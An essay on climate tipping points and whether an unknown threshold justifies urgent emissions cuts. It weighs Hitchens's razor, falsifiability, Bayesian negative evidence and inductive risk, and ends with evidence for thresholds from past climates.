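# Unknown Climate Tipping Points, Urgent Action and the Burden of Proof

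## The argument from an unknown threshold, and the objection to it

Much of the harm from climate change grows roughly in proportion to warming, but some parts of the Earth system may behave differently. An ice sheet or an ocean current may change little as the planet warms and then, past a certain temperature, shift into another state and keep shifting even if the warming stops. Climate scientists call such a part a tipping element and call that temperature its tipping threshold, commonly known as a tipping point. The shift itself, the tipping event, can come long after the planet has crossed the threshold. For most tipping elements, nobody knows where the threshold is.

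Some scientists argue that greenhouse-gas emissions should be cut urgently because the threshold is unknown and may be close. Critics answer that no observation could refute the claim that a threshold exists somewhere, and that a claim made without evidence can be dismissed without evidence. The dispute is partly about climate physics, but mostly about what to conclude from not knowing where the threshold is.

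### What a tipping point is

The usual picture of a tipping point is a ball resting in a valley, with another valley on the far side of a ridge. If the ball is nudged slightly, it rolls back. Warming lowers the ridge and makes the first valley shallower, so a nudge that once had no lasting effect can carry the ball across. At the threshold the first valley disappears and the ball rolls into the other without a nudge. Cooling the planet a little afterwards restores the first valley, but the ball stays in the other one.

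A climate tipping point comes from a self-amplifying feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. The standard example is the loss of the ice sheets that cover Greenland and Antarctica. In *Is There Still Time to Avoid ‘Dangerous Anthropogenic Interference’ with Global Climate?* (2005), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen described how this might happen. Summer meltwater drains to the base of the ice and lubricates it, so the ice flows faster towards the sea, while a warming ocean thins the floating shelves that hold the ice back. But warmer air also brings more snow, which thickens the interior. Sea level therefore rises slowly at first, then faster once the ice losses outpace the snowfall.

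The other common example is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm, salty water north in the Atlantic. Salt helps the water sink in the cold north, and this sinking helps sustain the circulation, so a weaker flow delivers less salt and weakens further.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined a tipping point in its Sixth Assessment Report as a "critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The word "often" makes both abruptness and irreversibility optional, and the definition doesn't mention feedback. The report's glossary defines a "climate threshold" even more broadly, as any limit beyond which the system's behaviour changes qualitatively. Scientists at a workshop in Paris in November 2025, whose proceedings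 appear in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), found the tipping-point definition too vague. They proposed defining the tipping element instead, as a component of the Earth system that undergoes self-reinforcing changes, abrupt or not reversible on human timescales, when it crosses a critical threshold. The IPCC has not yet adopted this wording, but it specifies a mechanism, self-reinforcing change, that scientists can look for.

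"Irreversible" rarely means permanent. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate treats it as a question of time scale. An extinct species is gone for good, air pollution particles clear within weeks of a cut in emissions, and carbon dioxide will stay above its pre-industrial level for centuries under any scenario. For tipping elements, the relevant sense is that the system stays in its new state even after the forcing (the push that people give the climate, chiefly through greenhouse gases) is reduced. According to *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, a study of four tipping elements, returning the forcing to its pre-industrial level will often fail to reverse the change. *Extreme Events Contributing to Tipping Elements and Tipping Points* also allows a weaker sense, in which the system recovers but takes much longer than it took to tip.

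### From a lecture to an emergency

The phrase "tipping point" came to climate science from the study of cities. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, trace it to Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling, who used it for American neighbourhoods that "tipped" from white to Black once the non-white share of residents passed some level. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) popularised it. Climate scientists already had the idea of sudden reorganisation, which they called abrupt climate change. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a review of the field, credits the geochemist Wallace Broecker with the early hypothesis that disturbances to the AMOC could rapidly reorganise the whole climate.

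In October 2005 the Earth system scientist Tim Lenton held a workshop on tipping points at the British Embassy in Berlin with Hermann Held and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber. In ENN's *Tipping Points In Earth System, Not Always Smooth*, Lenton says his research on the subject began at that meeting. On 6 December, in the lecture already mentioned, Hansen told the American Geophysical Union in San Francisco that the climate was "nearing, but has not passed, a tipping point" and that action was urgently needed. By January 2006 tipping points were on the front page of *The Washington Post*, according to *December 6, 2005* (2025), an entry on the climate-history site All Our Yesterdays.

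Hansen gave reasons for placing the danger at roughly 1 °C of further warming, rather than arguing from ignorance. In the last warm period between ice ages, about 120,000 years ago, the world was at most about 1 °C warmer than in 2005, and the sea probably stood 5 or 6 metres higher. Around three million years ago, when temperatures were 2 or 3 °C higher, the sea stood some 25 metres higher, give or take 10. These figures link modest warming to very large rises in sea level, but they are weaker evidence of a threshold, since steep but gradual melting could end at the same heights. Hansen also used "tipping point" loosely, counting the loss of Arctic summer sea ice as a potential one while saying that it was "not a runaway feedback or instability".

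Lenton and Schellnhuber (2007), in *Tipping the scales*, drew a policy rule from the idea. As Kopp and colleagues quote it, governments can exclude any climate strategy that clearly does not avert the risk of reaching a tipping point. The rule is easy to follow when the threshold is known, but when it is unknown it is hard to tell which strategies to exclude, because every strategy that permits further warming leaves some risk.

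The following year Lenton and colleagues published *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*, the source of the field's vocabulary. The paper formally defined a tipping point as a critical value of a control parameter, such as temperature, beyond which a tiny disturbance produces a significant change in the system. Lenton and colleagues admitted that few tipping points had been convincingly established, but justified listing candidates by the growing political demand for binding temperature targets.

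The argument took its best-known form in November 2019, when Lenton, Schellnhuber and five others published the comment *Climate tipping points – too risky to bet against* in *Nature*. The comment argued that more than half of the tipping elements identified a decade earlier were now "active", including the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and the AMOC, and that the world might already have crossed the threshold for a cascade in which one sets off another. If damaging cascades can occur and "a global tipping cannot be ruled out", it argued, civilisation faces an existential threat. It added that erring on the side of danger was not responsible. In a release from his university, Exeter, titled *Nine climate tipping points now “active”, warn scientists*, Lenton said it was "no longer responsible to wait and see".

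That comment offers two kinds of support. It reports measured changes in the ice and the forests, which are evidence, good or bad, about particular places. It also uses the phrase "cannot be ruled out", which is about the limits of knowledge. Critics of the argument mostly have this second kind in mind.

### The argument in four steps

Without the measurements, the threshold argument runs like this:

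1. A tipping threshold exists: at some level of warming, at least one tipping element will reorganise.
2. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, and it may be near.
3. Crossing it would be very harmful and hard to reverse.
4. Therefore, people should cut emissions urgently.

The first three steps describe the world, but the fourth tells people what to do, so the argument needs a principle connecting them, roughly that when a grave and lasting harm may be close, one should act before knowing how close. People who make the argument seldom state this principle. Someone could accept steps 1 to 3 and still reject step 4 by rejecting the principle, perhaps because urgent cuts would be harmful too.

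Step 1 also assumes a single threshold temperature. Kopp and colleagues point out that in at least some global climate models, the AMOC collapses in some runs and survives in others under identical emissions. In that case, the proponent would do better to describe a probability of collapse that rises with warming than a fixed threshold.

The problem with step 2 is that "may" is ambiguous. It can mean that nobody has excluded a nearby threshold, which takes no evidence to assert, since the same is true of a great many things. It can also mean that there is a real chance of a nearby threshold, which does require evidence. A 2022 review put the AMOC's threshold between 1.4 °C and 8.0 °C of warming, with low confidence. The range begins close to today's temperatures, so it gives some support to the second reading, but it is also compatible with a threshold that the world never reaches.

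This bears on whether the argument is about risk in the ordinary sense, which combines how likely a loss is with how large it would be. Where experts cannot agree on the likelihood, they face deep uncertainty and cannot multiply the two in the usual way. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report blurred the difference by using "low-likelihood, high-impact" both for outcomes whose probability is low and for outcomes whose probability is not well known. The scientists in Paris objected that readers would think the IPCC had assessed the likelihood and found it low, and suggested speaking of "High Impact Potential" events instead. An unknown probability could be small or large, and each side in the dispute tends to forget the possibility that does not suit it.

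Then there is "urgently". It can mean acting sooner, acting more, or acting at any cost, and the three need different support.

Hansen argued mainly for acting sooner. The climate lags behind its causes, and he estimated that gases already in the air in 2005 would cause another 0.6 °C of warming regardless of later action. Power plants and other equipment built over the next decade would commit the world to more. Both reasons hold wherever the threshold lies. The cost did not trouble him because he thought the cuts were practical and worth making for their other benefits too.

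Richard Betts of the Met Office, the British weather service, made a case for acting more in press coverage of the 2019 comment, which Carbon Brief's *Climate Change* quotes. He said that risks rise with warming, so if people want to keep the risks to a minimum, it is logical to keep the heating to a minimum. That conclusion depends on wanting to minimize risk, and people usually trade some risk against other things they want.

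The 2019 comment comes closest to "at any cost" when it says that "no amount of economic cost–benefit analysis is going to help us". It also gives a formula, summarised by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research as emergency equals risk times urgency, where urgency depends on how long it takes to act. According to the comment, the world was unlikely to leave fossil fuels before 2050 and likely to pass 1.5 °C by 2040, so the time needed, about thirty years, was longer than the time left, about twenty. But the twenty years are the time left before 1.5 °C, which is a limit that governments agreed on. If nobody knows where the physical threshold is, nobody knows how much time is left before it, and the formula has no value for the deadline.

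An unknown threshold is a weak basis for acting at any cost. If scientists knew that disaster began at exactly 1.50 °C, as Kopp and colleagues imagine for the sake of argument, enormous efforts to stop at 1.49 °C might make sense. But when the threshold could be anywhere over several degrees, each small step of warming carries a small chance of crossing it. Hansen once told a state utilities regulator that the emissions of a single Iowa coal plant could push the ice sheets past a tipping point. That may be true, but it is equally true of every other coal plant. It is a reason to want fewer coal plants, but it doesn't justify stopping this one at any cost.

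### The objection

Critics reply that no evidence places the threshold nearby and nothing could refute the claim that it is there, so anyone may dismiss the claim. The last step borrows a maxim from Christopher Hitchens, who wrote about religious belief in *God Is Not Great* (2007) that "what can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence". An older Latin maxim, *quod gratis asseritur, gratis negatur* (what is freely asserted is freely denied), makes the same point. The rule, now known as Hitchens's razor, puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim, so they must support it or lose the point, though the rule has its own critics.

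The objection that evidence is missing applies to the second half of step 2, that the threshold may be near. It depends on the first half, that the threshold's location is unknown, since a critic who says no one can place the threshold accepts this. The objection is strongest against someone whose only support is that a nearby threshold cannot be ruled out. Hansen offered sea levels and measurements of moving ice as evidence, so a critic of his argument has to show that this evidence is poor.

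The objection that nothing could refute the claim also applies to step 1. Suppose the world warms by 2 °C and no tipping element visibly gives way. Someone who believes in the threshold could reply that it may be slightly higher, or that the planet may have already crossed it but the tipping event is still to come, because an ice sheet can take centuries to collapse. Both replies are physically reasonable, and together they could account for any failed prediction for a very long time.

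The critic uses the razor to deny that the first three steps support step 4, because a claim that people may dismiss gives them no reason to act. This objection also relies on an unstated principle, which turns a rule about what to believe into a rule about what to do. The objection doesn't affect step 3, which concerns only what would happen if the AMOC collapsed, so the critic can agree that a collapse would be a calamity.

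The two sides therefore tend to argue three questions at once: whether a tipping threshold exists, where it is, and what people should do while that is unknown. Past climates and computer models bear on whether thresholds exist, and present-day measurements and expert judgement bear on where they are. Measurements alone cannot settle what to do, because the answer also depends on what emissions cuts cost, how much harm people will risk, and who must prove what to whom.

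A person may be sure that the AMOC has a threshold and still oppose drastic cuts because they think it is probably far off or that the cuts would cost too much. Kopp and colleagues, by contrast, want climate scientists to drop the tipping-point framing but still hold that every fraction of a degree of warming matters.

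## What the burden of proof can settle

A critic who uses Hitchens's razor to "dismiss" a nearby tipping threshold might mean declining to believe that one is near, believing that none is near, or continuing to emit as if none were near. A lack of evidence is enough to justify declining to believe. But believing that no threshold is near requires evidence against one, and justifying emissions as if none were near requires some view of what would happen if one is.

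Declining to believe that the threshold is near is not enough to answer the threshold argument, because the argument ends in advice about what to do. This is easy to miss because all three kinds of dismissal are reasonable at once in the examples that philosophers use to defend rules like the razor.

### The teapot and the presumption of atheism

The best-known example is the china teapot that Bertrand Russell imagined in a 1952 essay, orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars and too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody could disprove it, but if he added that nobody may therefore doubt it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. The teapot is a good answer to anyone who makes the same mistake by arguing that everybody must accept a nearby threshold because nobody can rule one out.

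Most people go further with the teapot and believe that it isn't there. They would plan a space mission without allowing for it because, as Russell wrote in 1958, nobody thinks it likely enough to take into account in practice. That is a judgement of likelihood, and people have evidence for it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga pointed out that a teapot could reach such an orbit only if a country with a space programme launched it, and the launch would have been widely reported.

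A tipping threshold is harder to ignore on these grounds. Scientists can explain how feedbacks that amplify a small change would give an ice sheet or the AMOC a threshold, but nobody can describe a likely way for the teapot to have got into orbit. The feedbacks don't show that the threshold is close. But a critic who wants to dismiss it like the teapot has to show that it is about as improbable, and that takes an argument about physics.

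In *The Presumption of Atheism*, the philosopher Antony Flew (1972) distinguished a "positive atheist", who asserts that God does not exist, from a "negative atheist", who is simply not a theist. Flew wanted debate to start from negative atheism, so that the theist would first have to give the word "God" a coherent meaning and then give reasons to think that something fits that meaning. He compared this to the presumption of innocence, which determines who speaks first and what they have to show. A court that presumes innocence does not assume that the accused is innocent, or it could never convict anyone. Similarly, a welfare office that makes applicants prove their entitlement is not assuming that most of them are cheats.

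A presumption against nearby thresholds would work the same way. Scientists who believe a threshold is near would have to say which part of the climate they mean, what would count as its tipping, and why they think it is near. Until they did, others would not have to believe them, but could not conclude that the threshold was far away either.

Flew also held that adopting a presumption is a policy, and that people should judge a policy by its aims. Someone who cares more about convicting every guilty person than about sparing every innocent one would, given that aim, be rational to presume guilt. Flew defended his presumption of atheism as suited to people who want knowledge, because knowledge requires good grounds. A government deciding how much carbon dioxide to allow has other aims besides knowledge, so it might reasonably choose another presumption. *Rethinking the presumption of atheism*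 (2018) concludes that Flew's arguments fail, including the analogy with innocence. Even if they do fail, a critic could still withhold belief for lack of evidence, which needs no special presumption.

### Denials need evidence too

The philosopher Michael Antony argued in *Where's The Evidence?* that the razor also counts against the people who use it. Its appeal comes from evidentialism, the view that an attitude to a claim is rational only if it fits one's evidence. Evidentialism covers disbelief as much as belief, so someone who believes without evidence that there is no God breaks the same rule as the believer they criticise. A critic who infers "no threshold is near" from "nobody has shown that a threshold is near" also breaks that rule.

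Negative claims can also carry a burden of proof, despite the common defence that only positive claims do. Antony noted that speakers can often turn a negative statement into a positive one. For example, "there is nothing supernatural" means much the same as "reality is wholly natural". Likewise, "there is no tipping threshold within the next half degree of warming" means the same as "the next half degree is safe from tipping". The second wording is plainly a positive claim, and a rather bold one, so anyone who makes the claim in either wording needs evidence for it.

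Antony rejected another defence, that it's unfair to ask for proof of a negative because nobody can give it. He replied that people prove negatives all the time. He could easily show that there was no pomegranate in his hand, or that the Sahara has no snow-capped mountains. A negative is hard to prove when it requires searching everywhere, and many positive claims are hard to prove for the same reason. The claim that no threshold lies within the next half degree covers a narrow range, so it's fair to ask for evidence of it.

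Antony also separated the burden of proof in an argument from the evidence that a belief requires. If someone says that electrons do not exist and fails to prove it, that failure does not entitle anyone else to believe in electrons without evidence. Physicists believe in electrons because of their measurements. Similarly, when a climate scientist fails to prove that a threshold is near, the scientist loses the debate, but the listeners learn little about the ice sheets.

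Some philosophers have defended a stronger principle that would let the critic move from missing evidence to disbelief. Norwood Hanson held that having no good reason to think something exists is itself a good reason to think it doesn't. Antony tested this principle on whether earthworms are conscious. There is no strong evidence that they are, so the principle requires believing that they are not. But there is also no strong evidence that the boundary between conscious and unconscious creatures lies above earthworms, so the principle also requires believing that it doesn't, and therefore that earthworms are conscious.

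The example also applies to a tipping threshold, which is a boundary in an unknown place. Suppose people agree that the AMOC has a threshold, but have no strong evidence that it lies below 3 °C of warming or that it lies above. Under Hanson's principle, they would have to deny both claims. The sensible response is to admit that the threshold could be on either side, and then ask how likely each is.

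People with no wish to defend religion have also criticized the razor. The Humanist's *Why Hitchens' Razor is Bad Epistemology* grants that it is a good heuristic, a quick rule that is right often enough, but denies that it is a norm everyone must follow. The article argues that some rational beliefs need no evidence, such as the belief that the future will resemble the past, since all use of evidence depends on it. It also argues that the razor is itself asserted without evidence, so by its own rule anyone may dismiss it.

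The point about basic beliefs does little to help the threshold argument, because "a threshold may be near" is an ordinary claim about the world and needs support. The charge that the razor refutes itself is weaker than it looks, because a defender can call the razor a rule for handling assertions rather than an assertion. The Humanist answers that rules compete, so they need justification too. The usual justification for a heuristic is that it saves effort and its occasional mistakes don't matter much. That holds for most unsupported claims people meet in a day. It is less convincing when one mistake could be very large, and a critic who applies the razor to ice sheets has to consider that.

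### What could refute a threshold

The critic's other complaint is that no observation could refute the threshold claim. This is a separate complaint because a claim can be impossible to refute and still have good evidence behind it. For example, no observation will ever refute the claim that some star too distant for any telescope has planets, but astronomers are confident that it is true because they have found thousands of planets around nearer stars.

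The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable event could refute it. A good theory, in his account, forbids certain things to happen. He also pointed out that an existence claim with no limit on where or when forbids nothing. If someone says that there is a gold meteorite somewhere in the universe, no failed search can refute the claim, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong place.

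The critic is right that no stretch of warming without tipping could refute the claim that there is a tipping threshold somewhere, since the threshold may always be a little higher than the warming so far. One tipping event would refute the opposite claim, that no amount of warming would ever tip anything, but no stretch of warming without tipping could prove it.

Adding a number makes a claim about thresholds testable. "There is a threshold below 2 °C" would be refuted if the world warmed to 2 °C, stayed there, and kept its ice sheets and ocean currents in their present states. This is a test in Popper's sense, although it could take centuries. But running it means warming the planet by 2 °C, which would cause the harm in question if the claim is true. "The next half degree is safe" is testable in the same way, and testing it could also cause harm. Popper asked only that a test be possible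 in principle, so neither claim is unscientific merely because nobody would want to run the experiment.

The two excuses that a believer in thresholds can make after a failed prediction also differ by Popper's standard. He warned against rescuing a refuted theory by adding an assumption made up for the purpose, which saves the theory but lowers its scientific standing. Moving the threshold up half a degree each time the world passes it safely is a rescue of that kind. Saying that the planet has crossed the threshold but the effects have not yet appeared need not be, if scientists worked out beforehand how long the delay would last. The delay is then part of the prediction, which fails if nothing happens by the end of it.

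Philosophy News' *So, We're Heading for Ecological Disaster. Are Opposing Views Not Worth Considering?* applies Popper to claims of catastrophic warming in general. The article is sympathetic to dissenters, but it concedes that it may be impossible to refute such a theory with a single test, because the theory is a bundle of smaller ones and a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is wrong. It suggests asking what would refute each part. For thresholds, that would mean asking separately what would show that the Greenland ice sheet has no threshold below 2 °C and what would show the same for the AMOC.

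### When silence is evidence

A critic might now point to the lack of warning signs so far, despite the warming that has already occurred, as evidence that no threshold is near. Logic textbooks treat "nobody has found it, so it isn't there" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Yet people rely on such arguments every day. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) proposed that the textbook cases are weak arguments, not unsound ones.

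The strength of negative evidence depends on how good the search was. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) sets out the calculation for a drug that may be toxic. It uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to combine three numbers: the prior, which is the probability that the drug is toxic before anyone tests it; the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects toxicity in a toxic drug; and its selectivity, the chance that it finds nothing in a harmless one.

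The same sum works for a threshold. Suppose that the probability of a nearby threshold is 0.30, and that scientists have a detector that catches 90% of real approaches and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where no threshold is near. The detector stays silent. There are two ways for this to happen:

- A threshold is near and the detector missed it: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03.
- No threshold is near and the detector was rightly silent: 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63.

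If the detector gives no warning, the probability that a threshold is near is 0.03 divided by 0.66, or about 0.05. Now suppose that the detector is poor, catching only 30% of real approaches and giving false alarms in 20% of the other cases. The two products become 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and the probability is 0.21 divided by 0.77, or about 0.27, which is only slightly below the starting probability of 0.30.

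| Detector | Before | After silence | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 10% false alarms | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Catches 30%, 20% false alarms | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Depending on the detector, a critic who says that silence means safety could be right, and so could a believer who says that it means nothing. The numbers are invented, and the performance of real early-warning signals would have to be measured. About sixteen silent results from the poor detector would provide as much evidence as one from the good detector, but only if the sixteen were independent. Sixteen readings from the same instrument, or from instruments that all miss the same kind of change, would provide much less evidence.

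An alarm and a silence can also differ in strength as evidence. Hahn and colleagues showed that when the prior is one half and the test beats chance, an alarm is the stronger evidence if the test is better at clearing harmless cases than at catching dangerous ones. The poor detector is such a test. Even with the lower prior of 0.30, its alarm raises the probability of danger by nine points, while its silence lowers it by three. Someone who takes its alarms seriously but ignores its silence is therefore not necessarily biased.

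The threshold argument is sometimes a stranger form of the argument from ignorance. The usual form infers that something doesn't exist because no one has found it, as in "No one has found side effects, so the drug is safe." The stranger form infers that something exists because no one has disproved it, as in "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't." Hahn and colleagues thought that even this form can be reasonable if the record is complete enough. Suppose a colleague organising a staff picnic says that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If everyone on the staff has replied, Smith is coming. If no one has replied yet, the remark is no reason to think he is.

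They tested the idea on 72 students, who rated arguments about train timetables, library catalogues, hospital notes and newspaper archives. Students gave the ghost-style arguments an average of 3.36 on a ten-point scale, below direct evidence but well above zero, and the ratings varied with the kind of record. The ratings show what people find convincing, which may differ from what ought to convince them, but the picnic example does not depend on these ratings. "Nobody has ruled out a threshold at 1.6 °C" would support a threshold there if scientists had examined every temperature and ruled out nearly all the others. If they have ruled out very little, the argument is as weak as the organiser's remark before anyone has replied.

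### When one side may carry more

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argued that it is usually a mistake to assume, as debaters often do, that one side must always have the burden of proof. When people are trying to find out what is true, both sides need reasons, and exempting one side makes the truth harder to find. They gave the example of stomach ulcers. Doctors believed that excess acid caused them, and when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported in 1983 that a bacterium was involved, most of the profession dismissed the report. A trial in 1988 supported their finding, but the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury thought the error was treating the acid theory as the default.

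They allowed unequal burdens where people want something besides the truth. Courts put the burden on the prosecution to protect people's rights, and formal debates have burdens because the judges are rating the debaters. Safety can also justify an unequal burden. If Tim hires a handyman to clear his gutters and offers his own ladder because the handyman's is too short, the handyman is entitled to ask for assurance that Tim's ladder is safe. If Tim can't give it, the handyman should stay on the ground. Both men would like to know whether the ladder is safe, but they care much more about not using an unsafe ladder than about not rejecting a safe one.

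The older ulcer treatments healed about 95% of patients within weeks and had few side effects, while the early antibiotics had unpleasant ones. Dare and Kingsbury accepted that doctors might therefore have been right to ask for stronger evidence before changing the treatment, even though the evidence for acid and for bacteria deserved equal consideration. A hypothesis can carry a heavier burden of proof when the question is whether to act on it than when the question is whether it's true.

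In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) explained this by what is at stake. They distinguished a duty to have evidence from a duty to produce it in an argument. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct doesn't normally have to produce evidence, because everyone already has it, but someone who denies it does. The duty to have evidence falls on anyone who acts in a way that would have bad consequences if their belief were false. It is heavier on one side when a mistake on that side would be worse. A driver at a fork in the road who has no more to lose by going left than by going right should follow the better evidence. The handyman has far more to lose by climbing than by staying down, so the case for climbing has to be stronger, and he can stay down without believing that the ladder is unsafe.

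Another half degree of warming would be harmful if it crossed a threshold. By the standard of Aijaz and colleagues, people who recommend going ahead with it need evidence that it is safe, or at least that the risk is worth running, even though they never asserted anything about thresholds. The same standard applies to people who recommend deep emissions cuts, which would also be harmful if the threshold were far away. The handyman loses almost nothing by staying on the ground, but a country that gives up cheap energy quickly may lose a good deal. The ladder case supports a heavier burden on emitters only if crossing a threshold would be much worse than cutting emissions unnecessarily.

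Dare and Kingsbury found two further exceptions, in which an unequal burden of proof helps reveal the truth. Buyers of used cars have to find the faults themselves, because sellers have a motive to hide them. Taxpayers have to prove their income, because they keep the records. Neither reason applies easily to climate thresholds, since nobody has private records of the AMOC's tipping point.

Hahn and Oaksford have raised a more general doubt about using the burden of proof outside the courts. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a standard of proof and a rule for cases that fall short, whereas people in a discussion can simply become more or less confident. In *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), argumentation theorists replied that some of the law's experience with burdens does help to analyse everyday arguments. The two views are compatible in the climate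 dispute. People discussing whether a threshold is near can adjust their confidence without declaring a winner, but governments, like courts, have to decide, and one option is to do nothing.

### How sure one must be to act

Philosophers of science discuss the link between stakes and evidence as inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) made the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin, and less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists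 had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked the question in that form.

Richard Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but should give them probabilities and leave the decisions to others, because the harm from being wrong about a hypothesis depends on how people act on it. For example, wrongly believing that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus matters much more if the vaccine is for children than if it is for pet monkeys.

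Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2, and so has judged the evidence for it good enough. For example, the review that put the AMOC's threshold between 1.4 and 8.0 °C required a decision about how sure to be before excluding 1.3 °C. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument, but tries to restore its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Heather Douglas, a philosopher who rejects the ideal of value-free science, urged scientists to weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly", as quoted in *Inductive Risk*.

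Both accounts count against the razor. If Jeffrey is right, scientists should not dismiss the hypothesis that a threshold is near, but should give it a probability, however low, and report that probability. If Rudner is right, they may reject the hypothesis, but only after considering the consequences of rejecting it wrongly.

Jeffrey's method also shows why acting can take less evidence than believing. He used the standard rule of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total. Suppose a cut in emissions would certainly prevent a crossing. The cut is then worth making if the probability of a crossing without it, times the loss from crossing, exceeds the cost of the cut. At a probability of 0.30, the loss has to be more than about three times the cost. If the good detector has been silent, the probability is about 0.05 and the loss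 has to be about 22 times the cost. If the poor detector has been silent, a loss of just under four times the cost is enough.

If the probability that a threshold is near is 0.05, people should think that it probably isn't. But if crossing it would cost fifty times as much as the cut, they should still make the cut, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. Under the rule, action can also require more evidence than belief. If the probability were 0.6 and the loss only equalled the cost of the cut, people should believe that a threshold was near but not pay to avoid it.

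This calculation needs a probability, a loss and a cost, and the claim that a nearby threshold "cannot be ruled out" supplies none of them. If an enormous loss could make up for a missing probability, almost any imaginable disaster would justify almost any expense, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. And if the cut would only halve the chance of crossing the threshold, the loss has to be twice as large for the cut to be worthwhile.

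### The doctor and the smoker

*Kuperberg's parable*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, illustrates these mistakes with a conversation. In the parable, which the mathematician Greg Kuperberg wrote about climate sceptics, a doctor tells a patient to stop smoking. The patient asks when he will get lung cancer, and the doctor can't say. He asks how many cigarettes he can safely smoke, and she can't say that either, though she wouldn't recommend smoking at all. He asks whether he is sure to get cancer, and she says that it's a statistical risk. The patient concludes that the science isn't settled and that he will go on smoking until she knows what she is talking about.

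The patient who asks how many cigarettes are safe is asking where the threshold lies. The doctor doesn't know, but her advice doesn't depend on the answer, because the risk rises with each cigarette. Because she can't name a safe number, the patient smokes as much as he likes, as if her ignorance were evidence that his present number was safe. In a comment below the post, Kuperberg called this scepticism a disguise for gullibility, since the patient had never asked for evidence that smoking was harmless.

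The first reader to comment, Max, took the patient's side. He wanted the doctor to give a figure, such as how much each daily cigarette shortens a life, and said that without numbers her advice was indistinguishable from superstition. Aaronson replied that the statistics exist, whether or not a doctor can recite them, and asked why the patient, who had no statistics showing that smoking was safe, wasn't superstitious too. The only excuse Aaronson could think of for the patient was that he was risking mainly his own life, an excuse emitters don't have.

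Aaronson is right about the patient, but his reply leaves part of Max's objection unanswered. The doctor's advice is good because studies have followed millions of smokers. Without those studies, "I can't tell you how many are safe" would be a much weaker reason to quit. Another reader made this objection, saying that the equivalent evidence about warming would require millions of Earths. Kuperberg answered that the Earth has had many climate changes over four billion years, and that rocks record them. If that record provides evidence about thresholds, the advice to cut emissions has rough numbers behind it. Otherwise, Max's complaint applies in full to anyone who argues only from an unknown threshold.

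A reader named Rahul proposed placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to change accepted practice. He suggested that this would have been the doctor in the 1960s, and today would be anyone who ridiculed a non-smoker. For the climate, the answer depends on what counts as a change. Either side can claim to defend the status quo, because cutting emissions changes how people live, and continuing them changes an atmosphere that, on Aaronson's account, has supported a familiar climate for about ten thousand years.

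Rahul also thought smoking made the comparison too easy, because a smoker gives up little by quitting. He suggested a promising chemist who has become sensitive to laboratory solvents, and whose doctor tells him to give up chemistry to avoid a serious chance of fatal lung disease later in life. The chemist would be right to ask how serious the chance was. An anonymous reader offered a starker example, in which a doctor advises a woman with a cancer-linked gene to have her breasts removed but has no idea what her chances are with or without the operation. She could reasonably refuse to decide on that basis, but she would be foolish to conclude that she was healthy. Even a wide range for the risk would help her choose.

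## Evidence that thresholds exist: past climates and models

The critic says the threshold argument lacks evidence, and this charge applies first to the claim that tipping thresholds exist. One clear case would establish that they do, and scientists have looked for cases in the traces of past climates and in computer simulations.

### Abrupt changes in past climates

Ice cores from Greenland record about 25 sudden warmings during the last ice age. In each of these Dansgaard-Oeschger events, Greenland warmed by 5 to 16 °C within a few decades and then cooled over centuries. About 12,900 years ago, as the ice age was ending, the lands around the North Atlantic returned to near-glacial cold. This period, called the Younger Dryas, lasted some 1,200 years, and then the region warmed within decades. The Sahara had lakes and grassland until it dried out roughly 5,000 years ago. Antarctica was largely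 free of ice until about 34 million years ago, when an ice sheet spread across the continent within a few hundred thousand years.

These changes are evidence for thresholds because the climate changed much faster than the forces driving it. Summer sunshine over the Sahara weakened smoothly for thousands of years as the Earth's orbit shifted, and carbon dioxide fell for millions of years before Antarctica froze. If the climate always responded in proportion, such slow forces would produce only slow changes. In a briefing on tipping points, the Australian ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes (2022) concluded from records like these that there is "no doubt" tipping points exist.

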